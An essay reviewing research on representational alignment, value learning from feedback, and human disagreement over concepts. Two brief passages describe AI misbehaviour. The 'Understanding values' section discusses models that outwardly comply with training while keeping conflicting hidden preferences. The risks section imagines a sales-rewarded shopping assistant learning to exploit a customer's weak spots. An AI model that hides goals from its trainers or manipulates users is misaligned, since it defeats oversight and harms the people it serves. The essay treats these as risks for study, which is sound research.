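Writing a list of relevant features by hand for every task takes a lot of work. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) get most of the list from a language model. Software first turns the scene into a list of objects and their properties. The language model then picks out the ones that matter for the request. For "bring me a fruit", it would keep an orange and drop a drill. Finally, the system blanks out everything else in the image, and the robot learns from demonstrations using only what is left. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) builds on this work and phrases the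 selection step as a plain question about which features in the scene matter for the task.

Peng and colleagues tested the method in a simulated tabletop world with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. Robots trained this way needed fewer demonstrations than robots that learned from the whole image, and did about as well as those using features people had chosen. Eighteen participants specified features by typing them from scratch and by correcting GPT-4's suggestions, and correcting was significantly faster. A four-legged Spot robot also learned to fetch fruit and throw away a drink from one demonstration of each task. Most of its failures came from software that mislabelled objects.

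In the simulation, the objects came with perfect labels, and three of the researchers decided which features counted as relevant. The results therefore show that GPT-4's judgments match the researchers' common sense about fruit and drinking vessels. That is enough for many chores, but a robot can't learn from it what a particular user has in mind, so the version that lets people correct the list is valuable.

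### When words and actions are both ambiguous

A user's words can supply some of that information. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) consider a user who guides a robot arm around a table and says "stay away". The words don't specify what to stay away from, and the movement could reflect many goals. The researchers give a language model the instruction, the movement and the shortest path the arm could have taken. If the demonstrated path bends around a laptop, the instruction probably means "stay away from the laptop".

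The language model then marks which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Training randomly changes each number marked irrelevant and penalises the reward model if its output changes. This is safer than deleting those numbers, because a single mistake could remove something essential. In simulation and on a real robot arm, the method did up to 15% better than earlier language-based methods and used up to 4.7 times less data.

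This narrows down the goals that fit a demonstration, but it still assumes that the user has seen everything on the table. If someone guides the arm over a phone they haven't noticed, the method could infer that they don't care about the phone.

A robot can also look for gaps in what it has been shown. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, assume that a feature people control deliberately will vary little between demonstrations, while one they have not properly demonstrated will vary a lot. Their robot names the features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. This recovered people's rewards significantly better than random requests or passive watching, both in simulation and in a study with a real robot arm. However, the test might miss a consistent misunderstanding. Alice avoids unlocked buildings on every trip, so her avoidance would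 look like a firm preference.

Users can also correct the robot's list of features directly. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) notes that earlier methods each allowed only one kind of edit, such as adding a feature, removing one or applying an existing one more broadly. The paper uses language to make editing more flexible.

All these methods assume that the person and the machine mean the same things by their words. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) questions this assumption with a thought experiment from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", and nothing the speaker does will rule that out. Machines have made comparable errors. For example, one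 image classifier learned to label pictures with snow in the background as "wolf".

The 2024 paper also describes a gap that is harder to bridge than Alice's. Young children who watch equal amounts of juice being poured into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one say that the tall glass has more juice. An adult who saw a child insist on the tall glass might infer that the child likes tall glasses, when the child wants more juice.

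The maze experiments don't test this kind of difference. Rane and colleagues could represent Alice's construal by closing passages on the true map, but removing details from an adult's picture of the glasses can't produce the child's. An observer would have to consider that the child judges quantity by height. Reddy and colleagues' method comes closer because it can learn mistaken rules as well as omissions, but someone still has to choose a type of model that can represent the mistake.

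## Learning a person's values from feedback

A machine can also learn someone's values by acting and receiving a score for each thing it does. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023; final version published at NeurIPS 2024), Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths give the example of a robot assistant whose owner penalizes it for stealing sweets. The robot should then avoid similar acts that the owner would consider harmful, without having to try them first. It should also learn quickly, since few owners would be willing to give feedback hundreds of times.

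Direct feedback removes one difficulty of learning from behaviour. The robot doesn't have to work out whether its owner has noticed a bike lane, because the owner scores the act itself. But each score applies to one act, and the robot has to work out which other acts should be scored similarly. If the robot groups acts as its owner does, a penalty for stealing sweets will also lower its rating of taking change from a till. If it groups acts by the objects involved, the penalty will lower its rating of buying sweets.

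### How a penalty spreads

The robot generalises through a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of any two items. In the theory, the learner uses Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method that predicts the score of an untried act from the scores of known ones. In the simplest case there are two known acts, and the new act is equally similar to both. The prediction is then

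prediction = c_new × (y₁ + y₂) / (σ² + c_old).

Here y₁ and y₂ are the scores of the known acts, c_new is the similarity between the new act and each known one, and c_old is the similarity between the two known acts. The variance σ² is an act's similarity to itself, which is 1 in this example.

Suppose that stealing sweets scored −1, refusing to pay a taxi driver scored −0.8, and the similarity between the two acts is 0.5. A teacher and a student must now predict the score for taking a coin from a shopkeeper. The teacher rates its similarity to each known act at 0.6 and predicts 0.6 × (−1.8) / 1.5 = −0.72. The student rates it at 0.3 and predicts −0.36, half the teacher's predicted penalty, from the same two scores. If the only alternative is a rude remark that both expect to score −0.5, the teacher will make the remark and the student will take the coin.

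A student can also be wrong about how similar the known acts are to each other. The table compares the two kinds of error, each of size 0.3.

| Learner | c_new | c_old | Prediction | Gap from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.72 | – |
| Student wrong about the new act | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| Student who sees the known acts as less alike | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.90 | 0.18 |
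| Student who sees the known acts as more alike | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.60 | 0.12 |

Errors about the new act distort the prediction more because c_new multiplies all of it. The similarity between the known acts only determines how far the two penalties count as separate evidence. If stealing sweets and cheating a taxi driver are nearly the same, the penalty for one mostly repeats the evidence from the other.

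Wynn and colleagues extend this conclusion to any number of known acts, but their printed general formula does not reduce to the formula above when there are two. Redoing the algebra for n known acts gives c_new × (sum of scores) / (1 + (n − 1) c_old). With this formula, the difference between the two kinds of error shrinks as the number of known acts grows. With 25 known acts and all similarities at 0.3, an error of 0.1 in the new act's similarity to the known acts changes the prediction by 33%. The same error in the similarity between every pair of known acts changes it by 23% if the similarities are too high and 41% if they are too low.

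The theory also measures the student's distance from the teacher's prediction, which may differ from what the teacher actually thinks of the new act. If the teacher would score taking the coin at −0.4, the student's −0.36 is a better guess than the teacher's prediction. Sharing a person's similarities therefore helps only if they are a good guide to that person's values.

### The simulations

Wynn and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated acts, each with a moral score between −3 and 3. The learner chose an act, received a noisy score and updated its predictions. It chose by Thompson sampling, which draws a score for each act from the learner's current probability distribution over scores and picks the act with the highest draw. This makes the learner try acts whose scores are uncertain as well as acts with high predicted scores.

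The perfectly aligned learner had a similarity matrix calculated from the moral scores. To reduce alignment, the researchers replaced the scores of up to 50 acts with random scores and recalculated the matrix. They measured alignment as Spearman's correlation between the original and corrupted matrices. They ran over 2,300 experiments with three kinds of kernel learner.

Across the three kinds of learner, better-aligned learners tended to receive higher average reward (correlations of 0.65 to 0.75) and commit fewer immoral acts (−0.70 to −0.80). They also needed fewer rounds to settle on the best act.

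As a baseline, the researchers ran Thompson sampling without a kernel, so that each score affected only the estimate for the act that received it. Below a certain level of alignment, the kernel learners did worse than this baseline. A poor kernel produces false predictions about untried acts, about which the baseline has no information, and may lead the learner to treat a harmful act as safe by wrongly rating it as similar to safe ones.

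These simulations overstate how well the kernel would work in practice. A matrix built from moral scores treats acts with the same score as alike, so it already contains much of what the learner has to find out. People also judge similarity on other grounds, and may well see refusing to pay a taxi driver as similar to tipping one, because both acts involve a taxi and a payment.

### Fifty acts and ten kinds of value

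For the study with people, Wynn and colleagues took 50 acts from the "Justice" part of ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral judgments. The acts include stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, paying for a coffee, and demanding a promotion because you hate your job. Two hundred people rated how similar the acts were, and each of the 1,225 pairs received over 20 ratings. Another 200 people rated the acts from 0 to 100 on ten kinds of value, with 20 people for each kind.

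The learners used similarity matrices from sixteen embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, and from four GPT models, which rated how related each pair of acts was. None of the models matched people closely. GPT-4 had the highest correlation, at 0.40, and the weakest models had 0.06.

Each learner then had 1,000 turns to learn from 25 of the acts. On each turn it chose an act from a random selection and received a score close to that act's average human rating. Afterwards it chose among the other 25 acts without any feedback. A choice counted as bad if people had rated the act below 50. The table shows how alignment correlated with the results. If alignment helps, the correlations with reward should be positive and those with bad choices negative.

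| Value | Reward while learning | Bad choices while learning | Reward on unseen acts | Bad choices on unseen acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
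| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

The study's best evidence is that, for nine of the ten values, learners with more human-like similarities chose better among acts they had never tried.

The evidence for safer learning is weaker. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, better-aligned learners made slightly more bad choices while learning. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad choices were mostly acts rated just below 50, while seriously bad acts became much rarer. That would still be an improvement, but a count of bad acts does not show it.

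Difficulty is the exception on unseen acts. Wynn and colleagues suspect that people's difficulty ratings depend on their own abilities and so reflect no common view. They call the correlation for difficulty not statistically significant, but it is slightly larger than the one for enjoyability, which they count as significant. So better-aligned models may really have been worse at predicting difficulty.

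The significance tests are doubtful. A correlation of 0.36 across 20 models could not give the reported p < 0.0001, so the analysis must have counted repeated runs of the same model as separate observations.

Wynn and colleagues also tested which similarities mattered most. For morality on unseen acts, alignment correlated with reward at 0.77 when measured only on pairs of one old and one new act, and at 0.50 when measured only on pairs of old acts. They take this as support for the theory. But old-to-new pairs also gave the higher correlation during the learning phase for eight of the ten values, although the learner doesn't use those similarities until later. There are 625 old-to-new pairs and only 300 pairs of old acts, so the larger set may simply give a more reliable measure of how good a model is overall.

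Two further experiments changed the similarities directly. In one, the researchers blended increasing proportions of the human matrix into each model's matrix, and performance improved for every model. In the other, they used either the human matrix or one based only on description length, and rewarded the learner for morality or for choosing long descriptions.

| Similarities | Rewarded for | Reward while learning | Reward on unseen acts |
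|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Morality | 80.0 | 71.3 |
| Text length | Morality | 44.1 | 51.6 |
| Human | Text length | 70.2 | 48.3 |
| Text length | Text length | 80.4 | 44.3 |

The learner made 38 immoral choices in 1,000 turns of learning with human similarities, and 594 with similarities based on text length. When the reward was length, the length-based matrix did better during learning but not on unseen acts, which the researchers attributed to its sensitivity to how they split the acts. The control shows that human similarities are not the best choice for every task, but it doesn't show that the similarities have to be human, because text length is a very poor guide to morality.

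All the ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and all the acts came from one category. The learner's scores were averages over 20 people, so it never learned an individual's values. Its representations also stayed frozen, whereas those of a network in ordinary training change as it learns.

Wynn and colleagues gave nine language models a list of past acts and their scores and asked them to choose the next act. The worst model averaged 2.9 immoral choices and most averaged less than one, which left little for alignment to improve. Alignment's correlation with reward was only 0.1. The models could already predict how people generally judge acts such as stealing from a shopkeeper, so a harder test would require them to learn unusual values.

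### Is alignment a prerequisite?

Researchers have made stronger and weaker claims about how value alignment depends on representational alignment. In an early summary that cites a draft of the study, Sucholutsky and Griffiths call representational alignment a prerequisite for value alignment. In the published study, Wynn and colleagues call it "helpful (although not sufficient)". In their 2025 survey, Sucholutsky and colleagues write that two systems can produce aligned outputs without aligned representations, and that aligned representations don't guarantee aligned outputs.

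The evidence best supports describing representational alignment as "helpful". In the simulations, the learner without a kernel found out which acts were good by trying them one at a time, and it beat learners with poor kernels. It could not have predicted the score of an act it had never tried, so a machine that meets new situations needs some way to generalise, though not necessarily the human way. The best kernel in the simulations came from the moral scores, and a person's sense of which acts are alike is a much looser guide to those scores.

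Research on figurative language also shows that outputs can agree when representations don't. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4's judgments of sentences agreed strongly with people's. But the similarity structure of the models' judgments matched people's much less well, and people matched one another better than the models matched them.

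The case for a prerequisite is stronger when a machine has to infer values from behaviour. Rane and colleagues make their claim about that setting, where misreading what someone knows can lead to the wrong conclusion about what they want. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) applies the idea to AI alignment in general, arguing that values cannot be compared or acted on until the parties can make sense of each other's representation of the situation, and that training on values before then produces only forced labels. But it accepts that current training methods work where the parties already have enough common ground. This makes the claim hard to test, because any success can be taken as evidence that the parties already had common ground.

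Representational alignment is not sufficient for a machine to learn good values. Suppose the owner in the worked example rewards theft, so that the two known acts score 1 and 0.8. The well-aligned learner now predicts +0.72 for taking the coin, and the poorly aligned one predicts +0.36. A human-like kernel makes a machine quicker to learn whatever its teacher rewards, and Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use this to teach it harmful values.

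In their survey, Sucholutsky and colleagues still consider representational alignment useful as one tool among several. A system's representations limit what it can easily learn to do, so comparing them with people's may help researchers explain why its outputs differ from people's. Good outputs in a test also can't establish that a system will behave well elsewhere.

### Understanding values and being moved by them

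A good score on a test of representational alignment is evidence that a machine understands people's values, but not that those values guide what it does. A successful con artist, for example, has to understand what victims care about, and might score perfectly on such a test by grouping acts into kind and cruel exactly as everyone else does.

In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) discuss models that comply with training while keeping preferences that conflict with it. Behavioural tests can miss these preferences, and they recommend also examining a model's internal activity. They warn, however, that internal measures can track concepts with little bearing on what a model does in a given task. A similarity matrix seems especially unlikely to expose the conflicting preferences, because a model would need a good grasp of what its trainers approve of in order to comply.

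In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the values that language models and people profess with the ones they act on. Ten models and 47 people filled in a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. They then chose what to do in situations taken from requests for advice on Reddit, where each option expressed a different value. The correlation between professed and enacted values was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

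In a second experiment, some of the models picked the option that best expressed a given value, and they were right 89% of the time. They did slightly worse when answering as a person who holds that value. The largest average drop was 3.9 percentage points, for Gemini, and the drop reached 6.6 points on achievement. This gap concerns playing a role, which is different from having a value.

Questionnaire answers may be only weakly linked to choices because some options were better advice than others, rather than because of a failure to live up to professed values. Someone who cares a lot about achievement may still tell a struggling parent to be kind. Differences in the quality of the advice are also the most likely reason that the ten models' choices correlated at 0.99 or more with one another and at 0.99 with the average person's choices.

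Averages also hide how much people differ. Correlations between individual people's choices ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, while the models were nearly identical. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used 150,000 queries and the World Values Survey to compare models with people, and likewise found that advanced models have a fixed core of values that does not reflect human diversity. A model that matches the average person this well may still need to learn a lot about its user's values.

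Looking inside the models shows the difference between understanding and motivation more clearly. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models using a theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged a model's internal activity on scenarios about it and subtracted the average on other scenarios, which gave a direction in the model's representation space. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with that concern lay further along that direction than other posts.

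All seven models that had only learned to predict text showed a separation for each of the five moral concerns, though it was often slight. This shows that a model can learn moral distinctions from predicting text alone. The later training that turns such models into assistants sharpened the distinction for care in a small Llama model and blurred all five distinctions in a small Qwen model.

Yu, Yi and colleagues also pushed the models' activity along these directions while the models answered a moral questionnaire. This raised or lowered the importance a model gave to a concern, depending on which way they pushed, nearly in proportion to the size of the push. So the directions affect what a model says about morality. But a model can use the same representation of care whether it gives care more weight or less, so finding the representation doesn't show how much weight the model gives it.

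One way to study the weights is to make models choose between values. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 language models sort the same 140 moral statements into nine columns by priority. Only eight statements could go in the top column, so neither people nor models could give every statement top priority. The researchers compared the resulting structures using Procrustes analysis and RSA. Models from different families varied considerably, and a model could score well overall but agree poorly on particular groups of values. Rewording the prompt also changed the results noticeably.

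One weakness of the comparison is that the human structure comes from differences between people, while each model's comes from differences between ten repeated sorts by the same model. Some of what looks like a model's organisation of values may therefore be random variation between its runs.

### How training on one value changes others

Developers now train language models on written lists of values, and each value can affect behaviour that the training did not cover. For example, training a model to be more empathetic can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such side effects before training.

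The researchers took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude AI models. They trained separate copies of four base models, which had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time, using two methods. The first method taught the model to prefer whichever of two answers better fitted the value. Public data allowed this for 49 of the values. The second method taught the model to imitate artificial answers that expressed the value.

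The researchers then tested each copy on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflicted. They scored how far training on one value had moved the model towards or away from another. Suppose a model acts honestly in 60% of the relevant scenarios. If training it on patience raises this rate to 80%, the score is 0.5, because the training has closed half the gap to 100%. If the rate instead falls to 30%, the score is −0.5, because the rate has halved.

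Liu and colleagues tried to predict these scores using five measures of how similar two values are. Comparing the values' written descriptions barely predicted the scores, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the text of answers that support or oppose each value worked better. The best methods used the model's internal activity and reached a correlation of 0.45. One of these, the persona vector, is the average difference in a model's activity between answers that support a value and answers that oppose it.

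A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation in side effects unexplained. The theoretical limit for any similarity measure was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions while the effects of training are not. For example, training on patience might make a model more honest even if training on honesty didn't make it more patient.

The models organised the values in much the same way. The similarities based on persona vectors correlated at 0.84 on average between pairs of setups. This suggests that developers could study the structure in one model and use it to choose values for another. Liu and colleagues also used persona vectors to sort 266 values from real conversations into four groups, which they call attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity. These groups matched the side effects of training better than two existing classifications did.

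Similarity also helped predict how firmly a model kept to its values. Liu and colleagues trained one of the models separately on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted a reply that went against those values into the conversation and checked whether the model continued to go against them. Models trained on sets of similar values resisted better (correlation 0.43). Similarity between written descriptions did not significantly predict resistance. Repetition could explain part of the correlation, since training on six similar values may give a model more practice at one kind of behaviour.

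These experiments support the kernel theory's basic idea that a lesson about one thing spreads to whatever the learner represents as similar. But the similarities that mattered were the model's own. None of the five methods used human judgments of which values are alike, so the study doesn't show whether the effects of training would spread as people expect if the model's representations were more human-like. Researchers could test this by collecting such judgments for the 66 values and checking whether training has less surprising side effects in models that match them.

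### Risks of human-like representations

People's similarity judgments include their prejudices, and a model that matches those judgments more closely will reproduce them. Suppose people rate a teenager lingering in a shop as 0.6 similar to theft on the scale used earlier. The formula then gives lingering the same −0.72 as taking the coin, although the teenager has done nothing wrong. The kernel treats morally relevant and irrelevant resemblances alike. Sucholutsky and colleagues mention another risk, that closer alignment could make it harder to tell a machine's output from a person's.

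Human-like representations may also make people easier to manipulate. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that alignment affects how well two agents can predict each other's actions, and so how well they can cooperate or compete. A shopping assistant that learns a customer's tastes from a few reactions can find a suitable coat quickly. If the seller rewards it for sales, it can use the same reactions to learn which appeals the customer finds hard to resist.

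## Disagreement: different judgments and different concepts

In the stolen coin example, a teacher and a student had the same two scores, but one predicted −0.72 and the other −0.36 because they differed about how similar the acts were. People can disagree for the same reason. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes divergence, a difference between two agents' judgments of the same matter, from misalignment, a difference between their representations of it. Psychologists have mostly studied divergence. The distinction matters in practice because evidence that would settle a simple difference of judgment can fail or backfire when the parties represent the matter differently.

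### Galileo and the Pope

In 1633 the Roman Inquisition convicted Galileo of heresy for holding that the Sun is the centre of the universe. Pope Urban VIII maintained that the Earth is. Oktar and colleagues measure the two men's divergence as the absolute difference between the probabilities they gave to Galileo's claim S, |P_G(S) − P_U(S)|. If Galileo gave it 0.95 and Urban 0.05, their divergence was 0.9.

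Now suppose someone had asked both men where Mars would appear next month, or whether there would be an eclipse on a certain date. Early Sun-centred and Earth-centred models made very similar predictions about what people would see from Earth, so the divergence would have been close to zero. An observer who collected only such predictions would have concluded that the two men agreed about the solar system.

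Similarity judgments would have revealed the difference if both men had been asked whether Mars is more like the Earth or the Sun. Urban would presumably have chosen the Sun, since in the older astronomy Mars and the Sun both circle the Earth. Galileo would have chosen the Earth, because in his view it circles the Sun as Mars does. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) would turn ratings of many such pairs into a measure of the two men's misalignment.

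### Vaccine mandates in four combinations

Oktar and colleagues use vaccine mandates to show that divergence and misalignment can occur separately or together. In their example, people judge whether vaccination should be compulsory. An imagined researcher measures one part of each person's representation, their belief about whether scientific research or corporate profit drives vaccine development. People also differ in how much they trust the institutions involved, but the researcher has not measured this.

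| | Same judgment | Different judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Same account of where vaccines come from | Both credit scientific research and trust it, so both favour a mandate. | Both credit scientific research, but only one trusts it and favours a mandate. |
| Different accounts | One credits research and the other credits companies. Each trusts the institution they credit, so both favour a mandate. | One credits research and trusts it. The other credits companies, distrusts them and opposes a mandate. |

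When someone makes a judgment, it follows from their representation, but over time their judgments can also change that representation. A Republican who ends up opposing a Democrat in a debate about mandates might infer from this that they themselves care about bodily autonomy, and then rely on that value in later arguments.

### Why shared evidence can drive people apart

When two people who disagree see the same evidence, they can rationally move further apart if they differ about how the evidence relates to the truth. Two psychologists claimed otherwise in 1982, writing that such a response would defy "any normative strategy imaginable".

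Suppose two people both give a claim about the climate a probability of 0.5. One thinks a certain source is right 80% of the time, and the other thinks it is right only 20% of the time. The source asserts the claim. By Bayes' rule, the first person's probability becomes

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8,

and the second person's becomes 0.2. If the source makes further assertions, each resting on fresh evidence, the gap widens.

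| Assertions heard | Thinks the source is right 80% of the time | Thinks it is right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Neither person has made a mistake in reasoning. They reach opposite conclusions because they began with opposite views of the source.

The gap becomes this wide only because each person is certain how reliable the source is. Suppose the first person gives an 80% chance that the source is right 80% of the time and a 20% chance that it is right 20% of the time, while the second reverses these chances. After one assertion, the probabilities they give the claim are 0.68 and 0.32, and after two they are 0.76 and 0.24. However many assertions they hear, the first person's probability never rises above 0.8 and the second's never falls below 0.2. Being somewhat unsure how reliable a source is therefore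 limits the polarisation but does not prevent it.

### Evidence that bears on the representation

Evidence about the source's reliability can bring these two people closer to agreement, but more assertions about the climate will not. Suppose the distrustful person checks three of the source's claims on questions whose answers are already known, and all three are right. Each correct claim multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by four, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 16:1, a probability of 94%. The next time the source makes a claim that this person considers a toss-up, they will raise their probability for it from 0.5 to 0.76 instead of lowering it to 0.32.

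Oktar and colleagues draw the same lesson for vaccines. More data on the benefits may not persuade someone who believes that science is corrupt, but evidence that science is relatively unbiased might. Their paper doesn't test this advice, and the advice couldn't help with someone who is completely certain that the source is unreliable, because no evidence can change a probability of zero.

Astronomers faced a similar problem. Stars look the same size all year, and both sides of the debate over the Earth's place could count this as support. The Earth-centred view held that the stars are always the same distance from the Earth, while the Sun-centred view held that they are so distant that the Earth's movement makes no visible difference.

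The phases of Venus were more useful because they ruled out the traditional Earth-centred model. A telescope shows that Venus has a full set of phases, like the Moon, which would be impossible if it always stayed between the Earth and the Sun, as that model required. But the phases fit both the Sun-centred model and Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. Evidence that distinguishes two representations may not distinguish both of them from a third, so the parties need to know which alternatives are under consideration.

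Researchers can find the most revealing questions by searching for items on which the predictions of two candidate representations differ most. They have done this in simple domains such as judging faces, but nobody has a comparable method for a subject as broad as vaccination.

### How far people's concepts differ

The Galileo example involves two rival theories, but people's representations also differ on everyday matters. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people in the United States and gave each of them one animal or one politician. Someone given "finch" saw every pair of nine other animals, such as a whale and a penguin, and chose which of the two was more like a finch. There were 36 pairs, and each appeared twice.

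People gave the same answer both times on 88% of the questions, so they were not guessing. Marti and colleagues put agreement between different people at 50% on average, ranging from 33% to 62% across concepts, and conclude that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But these figures can't be a plain count of matching answers, because with two possible answers even an evenly split group agrees about half the time, so no concept could score 33%. They must measure something else, perhaps agreement beyond chance.

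The main analysis doesn't depend on that number. A statistical model sorted the people who had judged the same word into groups with similar answers. It favoured fewer groups, adding another only when people's answers differed by more than their own inconsistency would explain. With about 90 people for each word, it found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians.

To estimate how many groups the sample had missed, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If many groups contain only one person, there are probably others that nobody in the sample belongs to. In its basic form, the method adds roughly a²/(2b) unseen groups, where a is the number of groups with one member and b is the number with two. If 90 people formed eight groups, of which three had one member and two had two, the formula would add 9/4, for a total of about ten. Using a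 refined version on the real data, the researchers estimated a total of between 6 and 50 groups for each word.

Some of these groups are rare, so the chance that two random people belong to the same group is more informative. That chance was 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians.

People were largely unaware of these differences. When asked how many people out of 100 would give the same answer, they guessed about two-thirds, almost regardless of how many actually did. Even people whose answer hardly anyone shared thought they were in the majority.

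In a second experiment, a thousand people answered yes or no to questions about features, such as whether a seal is graceful. They agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers but disagreed about "graceful". Fitting the model to their answers gave 6 to 11 groups for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians, similar to the first experiment. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement may be about the word "graceful" rather than about seals.

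The number of groups may be too high for another reason. People answered each question twice in one session, so they could have remembered their first answer. If their answers vary more from week to week, some of the apparent groups reflect temporary moods. Two people may also know the same things about penguins but interpret "similar" differently, one thinking of kinds of animal and the other of where animals live.

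### Different meanings and failed communication

Duan and Lupyan (2023) tested this possibility in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*. They asked people whether a word was more like another of the same kind or one related to it in some other way. For example, is a train more like a motorcycle or a platform? Among 80 people, those who tended to choose the word of the same kind for animals also tended to do so for manufactured objects (correlation 0.33). Some of the diversity that Marti and colleagues found therefore probably reflects differences in how people group things in general, rather than ten separate concepts of a penguin.

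Duan and Lupyan then tested whether the habit affects communication. Forty-eight people each gave three one-word clues to 20 words, such as "dark", "wings" and "nocturnal" for a bat. Another 154 people tried to guess the words. Pairs whose habits differed more did worse, but the effect was small. For each unit of difference, the odds of a correct guess fell by about 12%, which would turn a 50% chance into 47%. The confidence interval ran from a 23% drop to no effect. Only the habit for manufactured objects predicted success, and a close match helped only when both people tended to group things by kind.

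This is weak evidence that differences in meaning cause misunderstanding, although the guessers also couldn't ask questions, which is how people clear up misunderstandings in conversation.

Duan and Lupyan describe a survey that shows more plainly how such differences can matter. An official American questionnaire asks whether people have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. When researchers asked respondents what they had counted, 23% said they had included only cigarettes they finished, while 54% had included any cigarette they had taken even one puff of. Two people with identical smoking histories could therefore give opposite answers without disagreeing about the facts.

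People can also disagree because a case is unclear, even if they have the same concept. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) used cartoon faces to separate the two causes in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*. First, 253 people adjusted features such as the mouth and eyebrows to make faces look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible. Then 684 others rated the emotions in 1,028 of the faces.

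As expected, people disagreed more about whether ambiguous faces were positive or negative than they did about happy or sad faces. The average distance between two people's ratings was 0.88 for ambiguous faces, 0.72 for happy ones and 0.71 for sad ones. But people disagreed more about how well the word "happy" fitted the happy faces than about how well it fitted the ambiguous ones. Since the happy faces were not borderline cases, the researchers attribute this to differences in people's concepts of happiness. A clearer picture would settle a disagreement about an ambiguous face, but not one about what counts as happy.

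### How people connect their political beliefs

In 2022 the psychologist Mark Brandt introduced the "conceptual similarity task", which measures how an individual connects political ideas. People judge how closely positions and identities, such as support for gay rights and for gun ownership, go together. RSA can then compare one person's pattern of connections with another's. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on correlations across a whole population. These show which views tend to occur in the same people, but not which views any one person sees as connected.

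Cassario and Brandt (*Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems*, 2024) reanalysed three of Brandt's studies, with 387, 389 and 598 people, and added a fourth with 1,156. They treated each person's beliefs as a network. Identities such as party membership were more strongly connected to the rest of the network than policy positions were. People who knew more about politics and participated in it more had more densely connected beliefs. Attitudes with stronger connections changed less over time.

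Two voters can therefore hold the same view on guns, and so show no divergence, while one ties it closely to a party and the other treats it as a separate matter. The second voter may change their mind more easily, but the evidence for this is mixed. Cassario and Brandt cite an earlier experiment in which well-connected attitudes were no harder to change by persuasion than others, and people with denser networks did not consistently have more stable attitudes overall. All the participants were American, so the pattern may differ in countries with more than two main parties.

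Differences over abstract words are probably the hardest to resolve. Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words* points out that two people who disagree about penguins can look at one together, but they can't look at "fairness" or "freedom". People also attach emotions and parts of their identity to such words, which makes their meanings hard to change.

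### Whose representations should a machine match?

If people's concepts differ this much, a machine cannot match everyone's. Most of the studies covered so far averaged or pooled people's answers. Psychologists warned as early as 1963 that an average person may resemble no actual participant.

Suppose half of a population rates a penguin as 0.9 similar to a chicken and 0.1 similar to a seal, because penguins and chickens are birds. The other half reverses the numbers, because penguins and seals both swim in cold seas. The average is 0.5 for both pairs. A machine that matched these averages perfectly would treat a chicken and a seal as equally similar to a penguin, which nobody in the population does. Majority voting can also produce a set of answers that nobody gave, as when three people answer three questions and each is outvoted on a different one.

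Matching an individual avoids this problem but requires more data. Ten objects have 360 distinct triplets, too many to ask a new user about. A machine could instead learn the common groups in advance and work out which one a user belongs to. With ten equally common groups, it would need at least four yes-or-no answers, since three can distinguish only eight possibilities. Inconsistent answers would raise the number. This approach would probably work better for animals than for politicians, because identifying a user's group takes more questions when there are more groups and people are spread more evenly across them.

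Whose concepts a machine should match depends on what the machine is for. A household robot or a tutor serves one person at a time and can start from that person's concepts. A service that applies one rule to everyone, such as a filter for hateful posts, has no single user to match. Averaging people's concepts would hide the cases where groups understand a post differently, and those cases most need a human decision.

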